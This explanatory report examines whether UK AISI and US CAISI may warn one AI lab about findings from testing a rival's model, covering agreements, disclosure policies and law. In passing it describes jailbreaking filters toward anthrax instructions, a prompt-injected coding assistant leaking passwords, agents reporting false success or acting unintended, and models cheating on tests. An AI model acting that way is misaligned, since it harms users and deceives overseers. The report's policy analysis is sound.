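# Whether government AI testing institutes pass findings from one lab's model to other labs

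## What do the UK and US institutes test, and what do they learn?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that examine advanced AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which means studying a model before its developer releases it to the public. The developers, or labs, include competing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because each institute tests models from several labs, its staff may find a flaw in one lab's model that a second lab would want to hear about, perhaps because its own model has the same flaw. Whether anyone tells the second lab depends partly on agreements and law, but also on what the tests can find and what kind of body runs them.

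### Two institutes without a regulator's powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from ADS, the trade body for British aerospace and defence firms.

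In the US, the Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but kept the institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying a week earlier, about the government's plans for AI models, "we're not going to regulate it". In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The center's web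 page uses the new name, but a model assessment listed there still uses "CAISI".

The two institutes' mandates partly overlap. UK AISI aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its website also lists research on safeguards (measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests) and work with developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers voluntary agreements with labs and unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for security vulnerabilities and backdoors.

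UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is much larger than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff under an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). One CAISI director lasted four days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A center this small and unsettled seems unlikely to take on a job as delicate as passing findings between rival companies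 unless someone senior wants it done.

Neither institute can make a lab hand over a model, and that has not changed in 2026. In October, UK ministers announced a package of AI security measures that included changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy. It separately listed the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system.

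The American change was larger, but it also did not require labs to take part. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It provides for a voluntary framework through which labs can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. Under a separate clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if a major developer declines to take part, the government does not see its models.

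The order did change who does some of the testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, now decides which models fall under the framework, using a classified benchmark of hacking skill. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in designing the process. The NSA may therefore produce some findings about cyber capabilities that never pass through CAISI. The order also provides for sharing the assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which leaves open whether one lab may see results about another's model. When the administration finalised its tests in August, officials had not explained how they would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework's details might settle the question, but CBS News' *White House framework for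 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

The US government can act against a lab, but not through CAISI, which issues no orders. In June 2026 CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, made Anthropic stop offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, to users abroad, as SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts. A lab has reason to keep this in mind when deciding how much to show CAISI.

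### How a test runs

A pre-deployment test starts with the lab's consent. In the US, five labs have agreed to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. UK AISI has a research memorandum of understanding (a written statement of how the two intend to cooperate) with Google DeepMind, and has also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

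The lab then grants access, and the kind of access determines what the testers can learn. Through the ordinary customer interface, they see roughly what the public will see. They learn more from a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may know a great deal about it or nothing at all. If the model answers instead, they can measure its knowledge. Labs "frequently" supply CAISI with such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A lab may also tell the testers how it built the model, what data it used, and what its own staff found when they attacked it. The Congressional Research Service expects labs that join the new federal framework to face more probing questions on all of these. Deeper access improves the tests, but it also gives the institute trade secrets, which make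 any later message to a competitor harder to write.

Next, the institute's staff test the model by asking it questions, trying to talk it out of its refusals, or giving it tools and a long task and watching what it does. In the US, evaluators from other agencies may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. A finding, which here means anything the institute learns from a test, can therefore reach other parts of the US government before any company other than the tested lab hears of it.

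The institute reports its findings to the lab, which can then retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the release, or release the model as it stands. NIST hopes for "voluntary product improvements", and they are voluntary because CAISI has no veto. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so it may hold findings about products whose existence is a commercial secret. Every test requires the lab's consent, so a lab that felt exposed by one test could decline the next.

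### Four kinds of finding

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do well enough to matter, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. UK AISI tracks these capabilities over time. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). Leading labs tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another, so a finding that one lab's model is good at hacking helps a second lab forecast what its own models will be able to do, even though it gives that lab nothing to repair. The second lab could then test for the same skill and strengthen its safeguards before its own release. The finding would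 also reveal how far ahead the rival is, which the rival would want to keep secret.

A weak safeguard is a protection that testers can get past. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Labs protect their models in broadly similar ways, by training them to refuse and by filtering inputs and outputs, and a trick that defeats one model will often work on another, sometimes with small changes. A second lab would therefore want to know about the trick, and could try it on its own model the same day. But a full description of the trick is also a set of instructions for misuse.

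A security flaw lets an attacker turn a product against its owner or users. For example, a coding assistant might read a web page, obey a command hidden there, and send the user's passwords to a stranger. A second lab can do nothing with news of a flaw in the tested lab's private code, but if the flaw is in open-source software that both labs use, the second lab's customers are exposed too. CAISI looks for flaws of this general kind: the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office credits it, in a passage about Chinese models, with publishing research on significant security vulnerabilities. Software engineers have an established practice for handling such flaws, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes only after an agreed delay.

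Unwanted behaviour is anything a model does against its operators' wishes when nobody is attacking it. The standard example is deception, as when an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) fails at a job and reports success. Narayan described several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents, left alone for hours or days, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The reports came from OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. Because more than one lab was affected, the cause may lie in methods the labs share, though a handful of incidents can't establish that. If the cause is shared, other labs would want to know early. But these findings may be the hardest to pass on, because often the cause is unknown and there is no patch. Findings about cheating on tests are more directly useful. CAISI has written on its research blog about models that cheat on tests of AI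 agents, and any lab relying on the same test would overrate its own model until it learned how the cheating worked.

On balance, the findings most worth sharing quickly with a second lab are safeguard bypasses that work across models and flaws in shared software, because the second lab can immediately check its own product and fix any problems it finds. Findings about a model's capabilities or behaviour are more likely to change what a lab tests for next.

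### What counts as an onward warning

An onward warning is a message from an institute to one lab about a finding from another lab's model. Suppose UK AISI finds wording that gets past the filter on an unreleased model from lab A. Telling lab B about it is an onward warning, whether or not the message names lab A, while telling lab A is ordinary feedback. If lab A tells lab B itself, lab B still benefits, but this isn't an onward warning because the message didn't come from the institute.

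Publishing a finding also informs lab B, but it informs anyone who might want to use the trick too, so a careful institute would withhold the working details or wait for a fix. In June 2026, US officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter urging two White House officials to let CAISI publish the research. The pause may not have covered Chinese models, since NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story.

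An anonymised summary pools results and leaves out the labs' names. The five-month doubling time that Narayan gave Parliament is an example, because it describes leading models as a group. Lab B might learn from a summary that some filters fail against a certain style of attack, but not whether its own filter does, and it would probably lack the detail needed to find out quickly.

UK AISI counts "sharing findings with allies" as part of its work, and a British finding could well reach CAISI that way. But CAISI is not a lab and has no filter of its own to fix, so Lab B would still be exposed until CAISI, or someone else with the details, contacted it.

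## What do the agreements with labs say about sharing findings?

The published agreements contain no rule that requires or forbids telling a second lab what a test found, but only part of the paperwork is public. Britain has published three memoranda with labs in full. The US government has issued press releases about its agreements with five labs, but a search of public sources found no copy of the agreements themselves. It also found no copy of any access contract or confidentiality terms under which a lab gives either institute an unreleased model. Those access and confidentiality terms are the most likely place for a rule on whether staff may discuss findings with a rival lab.

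### The British memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that runs UK AISI, agreed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. Most of the text in the memoranda concerns public services, infrastructure and scientific research. The passages about UK AISI are short but became more specific with each document.

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February 2025. It mentions UK AISI in a single clause, which says the two sides will "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. The clause does not mention test results, who may see them or how soon. The word "continue" means that the collaboration was already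 running on some other basis.

OpenAI (2025) announced on 21 July that Kyle had signed the second memorandum with its chief executive, Sam Altman. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a section on "technical information exchange". It says the collaboration "may include" a new "technical information sharing programme" between OpenAI and UK AISI, along with work to deepen knowledge "across government" of what models can do and what risks they carry. The memorandum therefore anticipates sharing such knowledge with other parts of the British state, but it does not mention sharing it with other companies. The phrase "may include" also does not oblige anyone to set up the programme.

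DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, has the firmest wording. Google DeepMind is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum also provides for an "enhanced technical information exchange" covering AI capabilities, economic effects and "emerging security risks". It lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. Its rule on shared data covers privacy law and personal data, not trade secrets or test results. Under another term, taking part will neither help nor hurt Google DeepMind in "competitive processes", which in context means bidding for government contracts, not its rivalry with OpenAI.

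An exchange goes both ways, and this clause doesn't limit the discussion to Google's own models. A UK AISI official who wanted to warn Google DeepMind about a security risk first seen in an OpenAI model could therefore reasonably point to it as a channel. But the clause wouldn't give the official permission to share the finding. If UK AISI has promised OpenAI to keep the test results private, a memorandum with Google can't release it from that promise. Each of these documents is between the government and one company, so whether UK AISI can share a finding depends on what it promised the lab whose model it tested.

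Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a separate research memorandum on the same December day. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and first projects on AI's economic effects and on monitoring models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The company's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the focus as foundational research on security and safety. Co-authors normally both approve a paper, so Google DeepMind presumably has a say over publications from those projects. That is only weak evidence about whether the company may review a report on a test of its own model.

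All three DSIT memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding", and they oblige labs to do little. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before.

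Anthropic had not explained its refusal when ITPro published its article, so there is no basis for linking the refusal to worries about who might see the results. The refusal also did not break a published promise, because Anthropic's memorandum does not commit it to submitting models. Google DeepMind's memorandum does include that commitment, but the government could not enforce it in court.

### The American agreements

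The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced its first two agreements, separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the two companies feedback on how to make "their models" safer.

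This is the clearest American statement of who receives the results. The two labs receive feedback, and British officials contribute to it. The statement most naturally means that each lab is told about its own models, since each signed a separate memorandum. It could also be read, very generously, to mean that both labs are told about both labs' models.

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements. NIST said the aim was to bring them into line with the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme. It didn't give the date or describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the plan for feedback was kept unchanged, or whether the confidentiality terms are now tighter or looser.

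The same release, of 5 May 2026, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI's agreements "support information-sharing", lead to voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. NIST did not specify who shares information with whom. It probably meant sharing between a lab and officials, since the rest of the sentence is about products and the government's own understanding. The wording doesn't exclude sharing with the lab's competitors, but it would be a stretch to read it as a promise to do so. NIST also said CAISI had drafted the agreements to be flexible so that it could respond quickly as AI advances. That might help in an emergency if the flexibility extends to whom CAISI can inform.

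It is uncertain whether the American agreements bind anyone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the first two as not legally binding, but this was a trade journalist's description from before the renegotiation, and nothing in NIST's own release confirms it. CAISI's 2025 mandate, as summarised by the innovation-policy group SSTI, is to set up "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators. A voluntary agreement can still be binding. A lab may be free to refuse every test, while the officials who run the tests it accepts have a binding duty to keep the results to themselves. The British memoranda contain both "voluntary" and "non-binding", but the American material supports only "voluntary".

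Some arrangements may not be written down. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners that the government had vetted. The agreement came from informal negotiation, not a public order, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests that the nonprofit filed under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A similar agreement could also cover what officials do with test results, and outsiders would have no text to consult.

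The table compares the main agreements. Neither the British texts nor NIST's releases contain anything on the definition of confidential information, a lab's right to review publications or the passing of findings to other labs, so the table has no columns for these points.

| Agreement | Date | What is public | Wording on information | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and with OpenAI | Announced 29 August 2024, since renegotiated | Press releases | Feedback to the two labs on "their models" (2024) | Reported as non-binding in 2024, unknown since |
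| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Announced 5 May 2026 | Press release | "Information-sharing", recipients not specified | Unknown |
| UK with Anthropic | Signed 13 February 2025 | Full text | Continued research collaboration | Not binding |
| UK with OpenAI | Published 21 July 2025 | Full text | Possible "technical information sharing programme" | Not binding |
| UK with Google DeepMind | Published 11 December 2025 | Full text | "Enhanced technical information exchange" | Not binding, lasts 36 months |

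### The institutes' own disclosure policies

Because the agreements contain so little about sharing findings, the institutes' general statements about disclosure matter more. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government made a broad promise that the institute would "make its work available to the world".

The AI Safety Institute (2024) soon narrowed this promise in a description of its approach to evaluations, published on 9 February 2024. It aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". The same document lists information exchange as one of the institute's three core functions, and the institute meant to set up "clear information-sharing channels" with private companies, among others. This is the best published basis for UK AISI to pass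 a warning on to other labs, but it is not a strong one, because the passage is about the institute's work in general and the restrictions appear in the passage about test results.

Much then depends on what "proprietary" covers, which the 2024 policy doesn't define. In the earlier example, UK AISI staff devised wording that gets past the filter on lab A's unreleased model. Lab A owns the filter, so a description of how it works is plainly proprietary. But the staff could argue that the wording belongs to the institute because they devised it, and that they may show it to lab B. Lab A could reply that whether the wording works is information about its product, which the institute learned only because lab A gave it access. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the policy doesn't settle which is right.

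UK AISI also keeps the details of its own methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. A lab that knew which attacks the testers use could train its model to resist mainly those attacks, and the model would then score well without being much safer. A detailed warning to lab B would reveal part of the method, so UK AISI has a reason to hold back even when lab A has no objection.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post the AI Security Institute published before it changed its name, describes how staff protect what labs give them. The institute groups staff by role and gives each group a different level of access. Each group has a list of named members, who see only what they need to know. The institute also gives code names to every main AI company and every pre-deployment test, so that people outside the testing team can't easily tell whose model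 is being tested. It follows the government's standing procedures for commercially sensitive information as well.

These precautions would slow a warning to another lab but wouldn't rule it out. Because the groups are organized by role rather than by company, the same safeguards specialist may well test models from several labs and notice that a trick works on two of them. But the colleague who deals with lab B might not be on the list of people allowed to know about lab A's test. Someone senior enough to have access to information about both labs would have to approve the message.

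In the post, UK AISI said it was still "developing our understanding of how to disclose findings to a developer" where the findings might relate to national security. The developer here is presumably the tested lab. If UK AISI had not yet settled how to tell a lab about dangerous findings in that lab's own model, it probably had no procedure for telling a competitor. The post is roughly two years old, and the institute may have settled the matter since without announcing it.

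The paper also called for labs to give "non-logging guarantees", promises not to record the questions that testers put to a model. A lab that gives one may never see the exact wording that got past its safeguards unless the institute passes it on. Lab A would then be unable to give lab B a detailed warning by itself, because only the institute would have the full information.

CAISI's position is harder to establish because NIST's releases describe the purpose of the agreements but not what CAISI will disclose. The main guide to current practice is the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing reports on model reviews. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction. Testing continues, but the results now go to "internal government channels", according to Catenaa's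 *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. Both outlets are minor, but their accounts are consistent with the Wall Street Journal's report of a pause.

An instruction to stop public reports doesn't literally cover a private message to a lab. CAISI must still be able to talk to the tested lab, or its tests could not lead to the product improvements that NIST hopes for. It is less clear whether CAISI could share results with a second lab, because a cautious official who hears that results belong in government channels will probably ask before sending them to another company. The official may not know whom to ask, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department but also reports informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

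The pause also matters to other labs because published research reaches them too. In the letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish, Senator Budd's office argued that CAISI's research strengthens the American "ecosystem for model and benchmark developers". While CAISI publishes less or nothing, private warnings are more valuable to other labs, but it has no published rule for giving them.

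### The contracts behind the memoranda

UK AISI probably holds more detailed agreements with labs than the memoranda. It wrote in *Early lessons* that it had already carried out several pre-deployment tests, and it published that post before it changed its name on 14 February 2025. DSIT and Anthropic signed the earliest of the three memoranda only on 13 February, so the labs that took part in those tests must have provided their models on some other terms. The memoranda are also "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which means that they leave any such agreements untouched, but this is weaker evidence because lawyers routinely include the phrase.

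The material that labs hand over supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about their work with the AI Security Institute and CAISI, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that the companies had given testers "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A company would be reckless to share the design of its safeguards under only a non-binding memorandum that doesn't mention confidentiality. The labs most likely have separate written promises of confidentiality from the institutes, though they could instead be relying on the general law that protects commercial secrets held by officials.

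Commercial confidentiality agreements tend to cover the same points, but small differences in wording would decide whether an institute could warn other labs. If confidential information means only what the lab supplies, such as documents, code and the model itself, the agreement doesn't cover an attack that the institute's staff invented. If it also includes the evaluation results, the institute would need lab A's consent before telling lab B anything specific. The agreement could also prevent a warning by limiting how the institute may use what it learns. An institute that may use it only "to evaluate the model" can't use it to help a competitor, but it would have much more freedom to do so if the agreement allowed use "to reduce risks from advanced AI".

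Another common term lets the owner of the information read a publication in advance and remove any of its secrets. Such a clause might not cover private messages, so a lab that wanted control over those too would have to ask for it. These agreements also often contain exceptions, such as for disclosures the law requires. An exception for urgent threats to public safety would be the most useful one here, but the public record doesn't show whether any lab has agreed to one.

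The published texts don't show whether the institutes may warn other labs. The British memoranda are broad statements of goodwill, so the lack of a clause on something this narrow is weak evidence that warnings are forbidden. The American press releases are even weaker evidence, because a press office could leave out such a clause for length. The lack of a published prohibition doesn't show that warnings are allowed either, since any prohibition would probably be in a contract that outsiders haven't seen. Lab B therefore has no public commitment to rely on if, for example, UK AISI knows of a flaw that also affects lab B's model and doesn't disclose it.

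### Attempts to get the texts released

People have tried to obtain agreements of this kind, so far without much success. Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) has published its response to a freedom of information request for every access agreement, memorandum and contract it held with a list of companies, including Anthropic. But DCMS doesn't run UK AISI, so it was unlikely to hold the institute's contracts.

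The American effort has concentrated on the unpublished federal testing framework, which may settle when officials can share an assessment with other developers. The framework could therefore matter more for warning other labs than any of CAISI's agreements. Semafor reported that the White House previewed it in August to a select group of technology companies, so at least some companies may already know what it says about sharing.

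On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the framework's full text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July under the same order. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order's clearinghouse is voluntary and meant to coordinate the discovery and patching of software vulnerabilities. Its terms could therefore determine how information about a flaw in software that two labs both use passes from one lab to the other.

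Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, when it still did not have the framework's text. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it objected that the government was applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities". Eight days later, a coalition of advocacy groups told President Trump that the framework "must be public" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

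In response to the lawsuit, the government had released 132 pages by 15 September. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they were almost entirely redacted and showed little more than that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement in the case. Around the beginning of November, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to Protect Democracy and declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

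If Protect Democracy wins, the public might learn whether the new framework lets one lab see the government's assessment of another lab's model. CAISI's promises to the five labs that signed agreements with it might still stay undisclosed, because the August request doesn't list those agreements.

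## Could an institute lawfully warn a second lab without the first lab's consent?

In both countries, an institute could probably warn lab B about an attack that the institute's own staff devised, as long as the warning revealed nothing about lab A. Its legal position would be much weaker if it passed on material that lab A had supplied, such as the design of a filter. The bare fact that lab A's model failed a test is the hardest to classify, because the institute discovered it but needed lab A's model to do so. The relevant court decisions concern such things as bomb-assembly equipment and breathalysers, so applying them to AI models involves some guesswork.

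### The American Trade Secrets Act

A CAISI employee who tells a company about a competitor's secrets could be committing a crime. The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) forbids federal employees to disclose certain business information unless the law authorises it. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, and anyone convicted also loses their government job. The ban also covers some private-sector staff assigned to an agency, which could matter if CAISI borrows experts from industry.

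Despite its name, the Act covers more than trade secrets. Its text in the U.S. Code extends to information that "concerns or relates to" a company's processes, operations or style of work, including what officials learn through "any examination or investigation". Testing a model is an examination in the ordinary sense, so a result isn't exempt merely because CAISI's own staff produced it. If they found that an attack got past lab A's filter in 40 of 100 attempts, that figure would relate to lab A's operations even if lab A had never measured it. A general description of the attack, without the figure or the lab's name, would relate to lab A much less directly.

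The Act allows disclosures that the law authorises, but an order from the President may not be enough. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about its workforce. The Supreme Court held that an agency's rules can authorise disclosure only if they rest on a power that Congress granted. The rules in that case were based on an executive order, and the Court found their connection to any act of Congress too weak. Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing assessments with AI developers "as appropriate", but for the same reason it might not authorise sharing an assessment that contained lab A's secrets. A NIST regulation based on a statute would protect officials better.

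Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue an official who acts carefully. According to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government must prove that the employee knew that official policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure. An official with written approval from NIST's lawyers would be hard to convict.

A lawsuit is the more realistic worry. Under *Chrysler*, a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to review and block an agency's decision to disclose. Lab A could do this only if it heard about the warning in advance.

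Agencies may also be more cautious than the law requires. The law article *Free the Information* argues that they have long had authority to disclose business secrets in some circumstances but have largely accepted companies' claims of secrecy. The argument is weaker for CAISI, which is not a regulator.

### Who produced the information?

Federal laboratories often work with companies under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, in which the government contributes staff, equipment or services, but no money, to a specified research project. NIST said CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover "pre-deployment evaluations and other research". That would fit the definition, but the public record doesn't establish that the agreements are CRADAs.

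If they are, the answer depends largely on who produced the information. Section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code bars an agency from disclosing confidential commercial information that it obtained from the company. The laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections" for up to five years for information that the research itself produced, if that information would have counted as confidential had it come from the company. The director can therefore protect CAISI's own results but doesn't have to.

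The U.S. Court of Federal Claims applied the same distinction in *Hitkansut LLC v. United States* (2013), explaining that the protection varies with the source of the information. Two companies suing the government over a patent wanted records of research that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had done with private partners. As an example of the government's own information, the court cited electronic nautical charts compiled by a federal agency, which the agency could withhold for up to five years.

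NIST's standard paperwork seems to follow the statute. A NIST template (2018) defines "proprietary information" as confidential information from the company, including data that the company alone creates at its own facilities. Data that NIST's staff create would fall outside that definition but might still qualify for the five-year protection, which NIST describes as available for information "generated under the project".

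UK AISI's policy leaves open who owns a test result, and the answer is unclear here too. In *Hitkansut* the court described the stricter rule as covering information "derived from" a private party, which would help lab A if a judge applied it to a failure rate measured on lab A's model. CAISI has a stronger case for sharing the attack method, particularly if its staff devised it before they received lab A's model. If they designed the attack after reading lab A's description of its filter, a full account of the attack might reveal what that description said.

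An agency that discloses a company's information without permission can be liable even if it meant no harm. Judge Allegra (2008), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. USA*, found that the US Air Force had repeatedly breached a CRADA with Spectrum, a Florida company that had improved a conveyor for assembling bombs, by releasing its proprietary information to unauthorised recipients. Spectrum maintained that these included competitors, one of which then won the contract for a new conveyor. The government cited a website as evidence that the information was already generally available, but the judge rejected that evidence. CAISI would likewise be unwise to assume that lab A's weakness is public just because people have described similar weaknesses online. The agreement did limit the damages Spectrum could recover.

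The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs what an agency must release on request. Its exemption for business secrets, printed in a *Statutory Appendix* on the Supreme Court's website, covers confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". The exemption lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to volunteer the information, as the Supreme Court also held in *Chrysler*. FOIA therefore wouldn't stop CAISI from writing to lab B. The risk is that a journalist later requests a copy of the letter. CAISI might struggle to argue that it "obtained" its own attack method from lab A, and having already given the method to one company would weaken its case for secrecy. Under a CRADA, it could instead use the five-year protection, which includes an exemption from FOIA.

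### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to speed up warnings about computer attacks, but it applies to only some AI findings and its future is uncertain. The act first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress then passed a series of short extensions, including one until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. The act now expires on 11 December 2026, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not.

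The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires officials to have procedures for giving "cyber threat indicators" to outside organisations in good time. The Code's *Definitions* (2024) counts any information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control" as an indicator. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data. An attack that makes a coding assistant send a user's passwords to a stranger clearly qualifies as a method of defeating one.

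A trick that makes a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax fits the act's definitions much less well. The attacker steals nothing from the lab's computers and leaves them working normally, and the filter's purpose is to protect the public from the model's answers. CAISI could argue that the trick compromises the integrity of the system, but the act excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act doesn't specifically address AI and that Congress could widen the definitions when it renews the act.

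Even if a finding qualifies, the act wouldn't release CAISI from a promise to lab A, because the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* preserves contracts with the government and trade-secret rights. Lab B also couldn't use the act to demand a warning, because under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* the act creates no duty to share or to warn.

The act is more useful to a lab that wants to warn another lab directly, because it shields private companies from lawsuits over qualifying exchanges. Under the U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government*, a lab can also report a cyber threat indicator to the government without giving up trade-secret protection. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may become less willing to share information if the act lapses. A lapse would change much less for CAISI, which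 would still have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act and its own agreements.

### The British duty of confidence

UK AISI's position depends mainly on case law. The usual starting point is *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers)*, reported in 1969. A claimant must show that the information was confidential, that the recipient received it in circumstances implying a duty of confidence, and that the recipient used it without permission. The claimant doesn't need a written contract, so a lab that gives UK AISI an unreleased model has some protection even without a signed confidentiality agreement.

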